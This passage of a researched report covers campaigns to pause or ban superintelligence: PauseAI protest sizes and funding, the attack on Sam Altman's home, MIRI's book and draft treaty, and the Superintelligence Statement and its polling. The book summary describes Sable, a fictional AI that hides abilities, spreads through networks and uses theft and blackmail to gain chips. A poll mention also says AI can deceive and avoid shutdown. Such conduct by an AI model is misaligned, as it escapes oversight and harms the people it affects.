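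Protests started later in Germany, where a PauseAI rally in Berlin in September 2026 was one of the first of its kind. On 1 November about 90 people gathered at the Brandenburg Gate, according to the organizers' count in PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). The chapter has 15 local groups and says it has been in contact with more than 100 parliamentary offices since January, so protests are only a small part of its work.

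Sources differ on the size of PauseAI's march in London on 21 November. Anadolu Agency reported "hundreds" of people, while Mills reported around 1,000 without saying who had counted. A crowd of 800 or 900 would roughly fit both. The marchers Anadolu interviewed talked about human extinction and loss of control, and one wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems.

The march by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug on 5 December had broader aims. Hundreds of people walked from the BBC to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Mills reported, and police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* criticizes data centers and unfulfilled promises of new jobs, and calls for regulation and more democratic control. Some marchers carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us", but the organizers did not ask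 for a halt, so adding this crowd to PauseAI's would exaggerate support for one.

| Date | Place | People | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, first PauseAI UK protest | 2 | Organizer |
| 23 May 2023 | Brussels | 5 | Press |
| Up to about mid-2025 | London, largest protest | Fewer than 50 | Organizers |
| September 2025 | San Francisco and London, hunger strikes | 3 | Press |
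| 28 February 2026 | London, with Pull the Plug | About 300 | Organizers |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Hundreds | Press |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About 24 | Press |
| 1 November 2026 | Berlin | About 90 | Organizers |
| 21 November 2026 | London | "Hundreds" to about 1,000 | Press |
| 5 December 2026 | London, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Hundreds | Press |

PauseAI UK estimates, very roughly, that attendance at its protests doubles every seven months. At that rate, the 300 marchers of late February would have grown to about 700 by 21 November (300 × 2^(8.75/7)), which is consistent with either report. PauseAI's own following may have grown faster, because by its account half of the February marchers came with Pull the Plug. It is fairer to compare the November crowd with the remaining 150 or so.

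The chapter hopes to bring a million people to Westminster. Starting from 1,000, that would take ten more doublings, or almost six years at the same rate. It expects an AI disaster to speed up this growth, and thinks progress in AI will bring in more members than its own campaigning. Events in September support that view. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days, and Miller credited Coxon's resignation. On the day of PauseAI's protest outside Downing Street that month, the deputy prime minister, Louise Haigh, said the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing AI. She was referring to industry insiders, and the protest may have had little influence on her statement.

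### Why so few worried people march

In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) pairs this with the same survey's finding that 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. Many people evidently use chatbots despite fearing AI.

Benjamin Schmidt, who now helps lead PauseAI in Germany, thought about superintelligence as a computer science student ten or twelve years ago, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). He assumed that it was at least 50 years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build a machine they could not control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it. ChatGPT and then AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, convinced him that superintelligence was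 close, and he gave up his doctorate to campaign. Assumptions like his explain a good deal of inaction, because each lets a person take the danger seriously and still leave it to someone else.

Even people who see a danger as urgent mostly stay at home. In *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), the Dutch researchers Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed residents of a community near Amsterdam before and after a huge 1983 demonstration against nuclear missiles. They followed the losses at each step:

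- 74% sympathized with the movement's aims
- 59% sympathized and had also come across an attempt to recruit them
- 10% also intended to go
- 4% went

The largest drop in numbers came between hearing about the demonstration and deciding to go. A person who stays at home gets the same benefit if the protest succeeds, and one extra marcher hardly affects whether it does. This was one of the largest demonstrations in Dutch history, so 4% is a high figure.

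Strong belief alone does not get people to take part in protest. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Applicants who went were about as committed to the cause as those who withdrew, but they had more experience of activism and closer ties to others who were going.

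PauseAI is short of both. A large share of its British members had never done grassroots campaigning before, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, which describes their inexperience as a strength because it appeals to journalists and to people who dislike politics. McAdam's findings suggest it also makes recruits less likely to turn up. If tens of thousands did sign up in September, at most about one in twenty marched in London that November, though many may have lived far away or signed up only to show support.

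Those who do commit can be unusually intense. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, who suspended her astrophysics degree to volunteer for PauseAI because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She cries about it several times a week. A movement that depends on people this frightened will find it hard to recruit the many more people who are only uneasy.

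### Who pays for the protests

Some opponents suspect that wealthy donors have manufactured the movement, a practice known as astroturfing. In 2023 PauseAI said that it had no sponsors or interest groups behind it, but the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder, Goldman reported. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant to Elmore's organization to raise public awareness and build community engagement.

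PauseAI has had little funding for an international movement. Its leaders said in mid-2026 that the global organization had run on less than $600,000 since 2023, which they took as a sign that donors had neglected them. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year. The global organization had paid for all of it but could not promise funding after June 2026, and an early appeal to individuals raised only about £5,000.

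Some volunteers do receive money. PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 to pay at least ten of them €175 a month throughout 2026, and it has awarded more than €40,000 in small grants for projects. These payments buy organizers' time but are far too small to hire a crowd. Miller has also had to respond to suspicions that the extinction warnings are a marketing stunt. He told Foot that people's doubts were understandable and that he wished the warnings were a hoax, but that many leading scientists agreed about the risk.

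The funding record therefore supports a weaker version of the charge. Donors did not create the protests, which began with a few people and no outside money, but without donors PauseAI would probably have far fewer paid staff. The Future of Life Institute was involved in the pause letter, the Superintelligence Statement and the PauseAI march, so officials should not treat them as entirely separate signs of public concern.

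### The radical flank effect

The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's most extreme members on support for its moderates. Extremists can make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or they can discredit the whole movement. Stop AI is PauseAI's radical flank, and anyone who attacks an AI company in the name of preventing human extinction could become a radical flank for both groups.

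The idea draws heavily on research into the US civil rights movement. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), the sociologist Herbert Haines found that donations to moderate groups rose during the 1960s as more militant groups became prominent. He concluded that white donors had turned to the moderates partly because the militants alarmed them. Other things also changed during those years, so the timing alone cannot prove that militancy caused the rise in donations.

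Experiments have since tested the idea more directly. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg gave about 2,800 people descriptions of animal-rights or climate campaigns. Readers supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect. In a 2024 survey study, Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

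Research on real violence is less encouraging. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow estimated the effect of violent protests after Martin Luther King's assassination in 1968 by using rainfall, which keeps people off the streets more or less at random. He found that the protests probably moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters toward the Republicans. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared nonviolent campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence. They found that armed groups fighting for the same cause brought these campaigns no general benefit and tended to reduce participation in them.

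These results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Violence might make a moderate group look better than a radical one and still lose the cause votes. The experiments also told readers clearly which group had done what. The public gets no such explanation, and the names PauseAI, StopAI and Stop the AI Race are easy to mix up. PauseAI may therefore benefit less from the contrast, and get more of the blame, than the experiments suggest.

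### Threats and the attack on Sam Altman's home

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Kirchner, Stop AI's missing cofounder, was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in the city. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

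In the days after the attack, most of the public evidence about his motive came from his online posts. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier and written 34 messages. One, from December 2025, read: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When he learned that it would, he stopped posting. The posts suggest that fear of AI played a part, but they cannot show how large a part or where he got the idea of an attack.

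Both groups condemned the attack and said the man had never been a member. Elmore heard about it while traveling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and then had to spend much of her time answering questions about him. The attack immediately disrupted a lawful campaign, but lasting harm is harder to find. The Future of Life Institute published its grant to PauseAI US a month after the attack, although it may have made the decision earlier. The crowds in San Francisco that July and London that November were among the largest so far. But the AI accidents and warnings of that summer could easily have hidden any damage.

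Critics blamed the movement's message as well as the man. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher whose newsletter *AI Panic* criticizes the movement, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. She named Eliezer Yudkowsky and asked how long the people "fueling AI panic" could avoid responsibility. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought dismissing concerns about AI could lead to extremism, and cited the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after others ignored their complaints about new machinery.

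Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent groups give frightened people "something other than violence to do". She and Weiss-Blatt could both be right, since a warning might frighten one person toward violence while a protest group gives another a peaceful outlet. Two incidents are too few to show which effect is larger. Stop AI's forum refused to host talk of violence, but the group says the man had gone quiet several months before the alleged attack.

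## The 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They predict that if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, everyone will almost certainly die, and they deny that the title exaggerates. They call for a worldwide halt. The earlier extinction statement had won signatures by not specifying how large the risk was or what to do about it. The book became a bestseller and a congressman recommended it at a hearing, but the bill most closely tied to it would fund research without restricting AI development.

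### MIRI's turn from research to persuasion

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky soon decided this was wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. By the end of 2020, Soares had written that MIRI's latest research push had "largely failed". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls how gloomy Yudkowsky had become by 1 April 2022, when he announced a strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as a joke.

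In January 2024 MIRI explained why it had put policy and communications ahead of research the year before. Its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. The public and officials had also reacted more sensibly than MIRI's leaders had feared. Yudkowsky's TIME article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum by asking participants for their p(doom). MIRI thought its policy and communications efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but it considered every other plan even less likely to work.

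One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was better at research and should aim to convince government scientists and AI companies. A commenter warned that if alignment seemed to make progress over the next few years, an organization known for calling the problem too hard would lose its credibility on everything else.

That May, MIRI set out its plan for a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, including "a short, powerful book for general audiences". It left protests to others and hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky. It also gave three reasons for speaking bluntly:

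- Other organizations were already offering a diluted message, although many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI.
- Audiences can tell when someone is managing them.
- Nothing short of the full message would move governments to take such drastic measures.

MIRI accepted that this might cost it some invitations in the short term.

### The draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for people who had never followed the debate. They open many chapters with a parable and tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI model that develops hidden abilities, spreads through company networks, and uses stolen cryptocurrency and blackmail to pay for computer chips. They do not claim to know when or exactly how a real system would turn on people, but they are much more specific about what governments should do.

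MIRI staff helped them write *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the book's website at publication. It defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Since nobody knows how much more progress it would take to build one, the treaty would treat any unauthorized training above its limits as an attempt to do so. Two months later Scher and colleagues turned this text into the US–China agreement described earlier, which kept the training limits but gave the two countries much more control.

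| | Book's website, September 2025 | Revised draft, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 countries, including the UN Security Council's five permanent members | United States and China at first |
| Council decisions | Mostly by majority | Unanimous |
| New models | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Same |
| Further training of existing models | Ban above 10²³ FLOP | Same |
| Runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if the new agency does not object | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
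| Chips exempt from monitoring | Up to 16 H100s in one cluster | Same |

Training GPT-4 took more than ten times the computing power that either draft would allow. The pause letter would have let companies keep training models up to GPT-4's level, so MIRI's proposal is far stricter, even apart from how long it would last. The reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order was 100 times MIRI's ceiling.

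The limit on chips would help enforce one of the training limits more than the other. The drafters rate an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. At full speed, 16 of them would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could not easily break the main ban. But the same chips would pass the limit for further training of an existing model in about ten weeks. Inspectors would have to catch that in some other way, perhaps through the whistleblowers the revised draft would protect.

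MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also describes limits on research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, with exemptions for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. A country could leave after a year's notice, during which the others could make sure it could not build superintelligence. Members could impose sanctions on a country or group that tried to build it and then, as a last resort, launch narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks. Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes in 2023, and this version adds rules on proportionality and a review afterwards.

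MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. It suggests that the United States and China start by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Some critics say the agreement has no exit plan. In *New report*, a LessWrong discussion of the draft, one participant answered that the agreement would create a body with the power to change the rules. That body would decide whether to end the halt, but the answer leaves open what evidence should persuade it to do so.

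### Sales, endorsements and Congress

The book reached number 7 on the New York Times list for print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 for hardcovers, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These rankings do not show how many copies sold, and one commenter was puzzled that a book ranked so high had so few Amazon reviews. MIRI (2025) gave no sales total in its December fundraising appeal, but said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. The appeal fell well short of its $6 million target.

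Yudkowsky and Soares reached far more people through interviews than through the book itself. These included appearances with Ezra Klein and Sam Harris, and MIRI says they drew millions of views. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, interviewed Soares about a worldwide freeze. By June 2026, seven translations of the book were on sale, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). By then, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had also backed a treaty to ban superintelligence, at the close of a public debate with Soares and others.

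Some endorsements came from people with no history of warning about AI. *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Bourgon, 2025) quotes Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the geneticist George Church, and Jon Wolfsthal, who advised President Obama on nuclear security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, doubted that AI was heading toward human extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, also reported that many members of Congress, officials and staff had declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private.

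One reader objected that MIRI could have sent the book to many famous people and quoted only those who liked it. MIRI staff replied that they had sent out few copies, mostly to people whose views on AI they did not know, though some who never responded may have disliked it. The blurbs are poor evidence for the book's argument, but better evidence that by mid-2025 a former Fed chairman could recommend a book with this title without much fear of embarrassment.

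Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up a copy of the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026 and recommended it. His office's page for his bill, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, uses the book's title to sum up the risk and credits Soares with helping to develop the legislation. The book has clearly been taken up here, but the bill does not include the authors' main demand. It would fund research on detecting and preventing AI systems that form their own goals, and Sherman's office considers a pause unlikely. Sherman's concern also predates the book. He compared engineered intelligence to the spread of nuclear weapons in a 2007 speech.

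Yudkowsky and Soares also briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, according to 4o4 AI's *MIRI newsletter 125*. Sanders held an online forum on the existential threat from AI on 30 April 2026 and later co-sponsored the September bill to ban superintelligence. The briefing may have influenced him, but at the forum he cited many other experts too.

There is less sign that the book changed the wider public conversation. Six months after publication, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) opened an interview with Soares by saying that people had moved on and were using AI to plan birthday parties. The subject returned that September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views in days. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) attributed the renewed attention to timing, above all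 the growing anger about data centers, and did not mention the book. MIRI itself dates the "global conversation" to Coxon's resignation, company leaders' calls for a slowdown and a series of incidents with AI agents. The book may have given people a ready explanation for these events, but nobody has measured that.

### The Harvard survey

The book's message has been tested with before-and-after surveys only once, at a public talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares wrote up the results themselves, so Soares was testing his own talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the matched answers of 89 people, out of roughly 180 in the room, who completed anonymous surveys both before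 and after.

The survey's participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because participants chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one, from the 40–60% range to the next.

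People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

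The result in the experts row comes from two people lowering their estimates, which could easily be chance. The total includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

Participants also said whether they agreed with the extinction statement that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Agreement had little room to rise, going from 93% to 96%, a net gain of two people, but strong agreement grew from 73% to 85%. In a 2023 poll of US voters, 70% agreed with the same statement.

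Almost everyone in the hall was therefore sympathetic from the start. They had chosen to attend a talk about the book, so their answers cannot show how the public would respond. In addition, 40 people who answered the first survey are missing from the matched results, and those who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second.

The survey had no control group of similar people who answered twice without hearing the talk. Only about an hour passed between the surveys, so news events are unlikely to explain the change, and the evening probably did affect people's answers. But a control group that heard a different talk could have shown whether Soares's arguments raised the estimates, or whether people raised them because they had just spent an hour thinking about disaster or felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares did not follow up later, so the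 change may have faded within days. They also did not ask about a halt, so even a lasting change would not show more support for one.

### Objections to the argument

Some reviewers thought the book was well argued. David Shariatmadari of the Guardian found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Nate Soares*). Linß (2026) reviewed the German edition for a news agency in *Maschine gegen Mensch*, after that summer's incidents with AI agents. Linß thought the book explained the fear of extinction plausibly and found Sable uncomfortably close to reality.

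Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that do not quite work and premises they never fully explain. Collier complained mainly that both men fail to change their minds as evidence comes in. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among the main critiques. The charge of unfalsifiability points to a real difficulty, because if dangerous systems would pass safety tests, as MIRI believes, good results cannot count against MIRI's prediction.

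The philosopher Will MacAskill rejected both the authors' confidence and their remedy. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defended the book by arguing that nobody could be more than 90% sure of a good outcome, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book did not argue for a 10% risk, and that relying on a moratorium staked too much on a single policy. He is right on the first point, because a 10% risk would not justify the title. Someone who accepted only that figure might still want a halt, but would need a different argument from the book's.

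### Objections to the tone

A person can accept the book's argument and still think its blunt language loses allies. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a split among people who worry about AI. Incrementalists want to keep the trust of academics, companies and officials, and think moderate language works better with them. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might turn against AI if someone stated the danger plainly. Each side says what it believes and also thinks its approach is better publicity.

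The title puts some people off. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, called it hyperbolic and had not planned to read the book, despite spending much of the year reading about AI. Commenters on Bourgon's post expected the book to persuade few skeptics who already had detailed views, because it would not answer their objections. One commenter listed people, including Bill Gates and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who could be useful allies if they changed their minds or took their own stated views more seriously. Others replied that the book was written for newcomers, and that endorsements from respected people make more of an impression when the title is stark.

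Yudkowsky and Soares address the complaint in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website. They say that some officials in Washington already share their concern but cannot act until many more do, which requires open discussion. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. Their boldest warning was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that they were more worried about superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years. Soares argues in the essay, also released as a podcast by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), that speakers who seem embarrassed by the belief teach their listeners to find it embarrassing.

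The dinner shows that people can hide their agreement out of caution. It does not show how often blunt messages change minds, because this official was already alarmed. Soares also admits that his appeals for frankness have not always moved people. The officials who praised the book privately but would not do so in public may have been scared off by the title, or they may have been waiting for others to go first. Randomized comparisons of blunt and milder messages are better evidence of which approach persuades more people.

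## The October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released the Superintelligence Statement on 22 October 2025, five weeks after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. It has collected more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter, from a politically broader group, though the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. In March 2026 the institute and its allies repeated the call for a prohibition in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which unions and religious groups endorsed. The prohibition is one of the declaration's 33 principles, and most of the others concern how companies should build and sell AI.

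### The two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place at least until two conditions hold. One is a broad consensus among scientists that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the other is "strong public buy-in". It does not require the prohibition to be lifted once both conditions are met.

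The signatories do not define a scientific consensus or say how much risk counts as safe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. A 38% share clearly rules out a consensus on safety, but a 15% share might not. Because the condition uses the word "will," scientists would have to agree that developers will in fact build superintelligence safely. That requires them to predict how companies and governments will act as well as judge the engineering.

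Public buy-in is just as open to interpretation. It could mean a majority in opinion polls, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and the public could be America's or the world's. Companies could also try to create it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, remembers hearing people at the company say they needed to "sell the public on AGI" (human-level AI) or the public would not let them build it.

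The signatories did not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. When the institute's pollster asked Americans who should decide whether and how to develop such systems, international scientific organizations and national regulators ranked highest. But one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, so some people would probably reject the decision no matter who made it.

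Some signatories seem to think the conditions for lifting the prohibition can never be met. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control", which would make the prohibition permanent. Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, described the research needed to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Both could sign the statement because it leaves open whether the conditions can be met.

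The definition of superintelligence also varies. The statement's introduction describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a repost of the launch press release, uses "most" cognitive tasks, so a prohibition based on that definition would take effect earlier. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened by describing a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely". Such a ban would let a company build a superintelligence and then test it, which the signatories want to prevent.

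### From a timed pause to a conditional ban

The pause letter would have stopped the next generation of models immediately, but only for about six months. The prohibition proposed in the Superintelligence Statement could last forever, but it would cover only a kind of system that nobody had built. According to the press release, the signatories wanted "controllable AI tools" for health, energy and education, and were not trying to slow AI development in general.

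The organizers proposed a policy, whereas the extinction statement had named a risk without specifying a remedy. They also gave extinction less prominence, listing it last among the concerns in the introduction, after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the new text fell between the two earlier ones. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he explained that he had signed it, though he had refused to sign the pause letter. He read it narrowly, as a demand that nobody, under present conditions, build something that might plausibly be a superintelligence. He noted that most of the loudest critics did not expect such a system within a few years, so by their own forecasts the prohibition would hardly affect AI development during that time.

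MIRI's version of the prohibition would affect development immediately. Scher and colleagues present their draft treaty as a description of how the prohibition could work in practice. They would stop progress before AI could automate AI research, a point they expect it to reach before superintelligence. Nate Soares of MIRI signed the statement too, although he would have written a different one. A signature could therefore mean support for a rule that allows next year's models or for one that bans them.

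### Who signed and who did not

Hundreds of public figures signed the statement before its launch. The scientists included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who works in Beijing. Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, signed, and so did Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, who campaign on children's safety online.

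The signatories also included religious leaders, among them Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals, Johnnie Moore, another prominent American evangelical, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. Kim wanted clear moral limits before anyone raced ahead, while Moore called superintelligent machines "immoral" and unnecessary as well as dangerous.

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all signed the extinction statement in 2023, but they did not sign this one. Their companies were working toward the technology it would prohibit, so signing would have committed them to changing course. Their absence suggests that their earlier signatures were worth little as support for any particular restriction. They may still have believed in the risk, because someone can fear extinction and think a prohibition would fail. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of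 Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute newsletter, mentions researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories. Emad Mostaque, an early signatory of the pause letter, was one of the few AI executives to sign.

| Date | Signatures |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025, at launch | More than 700 |
| Later that day | More than 15,000 |
| End of October 2025 | Almost 65,000 |
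| Undated copy of the statement's website | 71,390 |
| After 24 March 2026 | 134,015 |

The highest figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters. Almost half of the signatures arrived in about ten days, while the launch was in the news. The 71,390 included 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, an online campaign group. Anyone can sign, so the total mainly shows how far the statement spread. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, which is a stronger point in the statement's favor than the total.

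### The poll released with the statement

The institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 US adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October. The interviews ended 17 days before the launch, so the poll cannot show whether the statement changed anyone's mind.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points and states that the firm selected all respondents randomly, by text message and from panels. If a panel's members volunteered to join, selecting randomly from among them does not make it a probability panel, and the firm does not explain how the members joined.

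The firm first described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. It told them that many AI researchers thought such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Two of the figures below come from subtraction, so rounding could shift them by a point.

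| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | About 34% |
| Answers the firm classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |

According to the press release, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence "until there is scientific agreement" on its safety. That figure combines the top two rows. Nearly half of the 64% rejected superintelligence outright, so only about a third of Americans chose something close to the statement's position. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% in the bottom row from 100%, which counts people who had ambiguous views, had no opinion or were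 content with normal business development as opponents of a race.

A sponsor can also get high numbers by asking about one policy at a time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. At least 37% must therefore have supported both (73 + 64 − 100), although a pause would stop the development they wanted regulated. Many respondents were probably expressing general caution. The poll is decent evidence that most Americans want tighter control of advanced AI, but much weaker evidence that they would choose a halt over strict rules.

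The firm also found that 72% of the group that scored highest on a test of what AI can already do wanted to delay or prevent superhuman AI, compared with 49% of the lowest-scoring group. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid shutdown. People who had heard about these dangers would score higher and also be more worried, so the result does not show that general knowledge of AI makes people favor a halt.

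### Objections and replies

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, thought people could sign the statement comfortably only because it left out how the prohibition would work. He said any real policy to carry it out "would not feel nice to sign". The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can declare a shared goal first and argue about plans later. Tegmark compared it to child labor, which he said people were right to want banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that a ban on child labor is far easier to carry out. Tegmark's comparison justifies a vague opening demand, but legislators who banned child labor still had to choose ages and jobs, and many signatories might disagree when a superintelligence ban needs similar details.

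Ball's larger worry was that a body able to stop everyone from building superintelligence would have essentially unchecked power, and he thought that without global coordination somebody would build it soon after it became possible. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. One supporter replied that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralizing power. Most such bans can tolerate a few violations, but this one could not if superintelligence is as likely to be catastrophic as its most worried critics believe. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarianism, though they expect a smaller risk than if the race continues.

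They also concede that it would give up the US lead over China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain perhaps six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The statement doesn't mention any country, which leaves this problem to whoever writes the policy. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed, argued that neither side wins by building something it cannot control. He pointed out that Xi Jinping had personally asked President Biden for an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. This shows that the two governments can agree on something about AI, but neither had to give up a model or accept inspections.

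Some critics suspected the prohibition would never end. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions for lifting it. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that simply opposed ever building superintelligence, but he did not see how research could proceed under a ban that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the conditions were there to win over people like Ball.

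Mowshowitz did not think anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and wanted developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level instead. Drug regulators accept some risk too, but they can have a drug tested on a few people first. MIRI argues that no small trial can show whether a superintelligence is safe. If MIRI is right, the critics have good reason to expect a very long prohibition, which MIRI would welcome.

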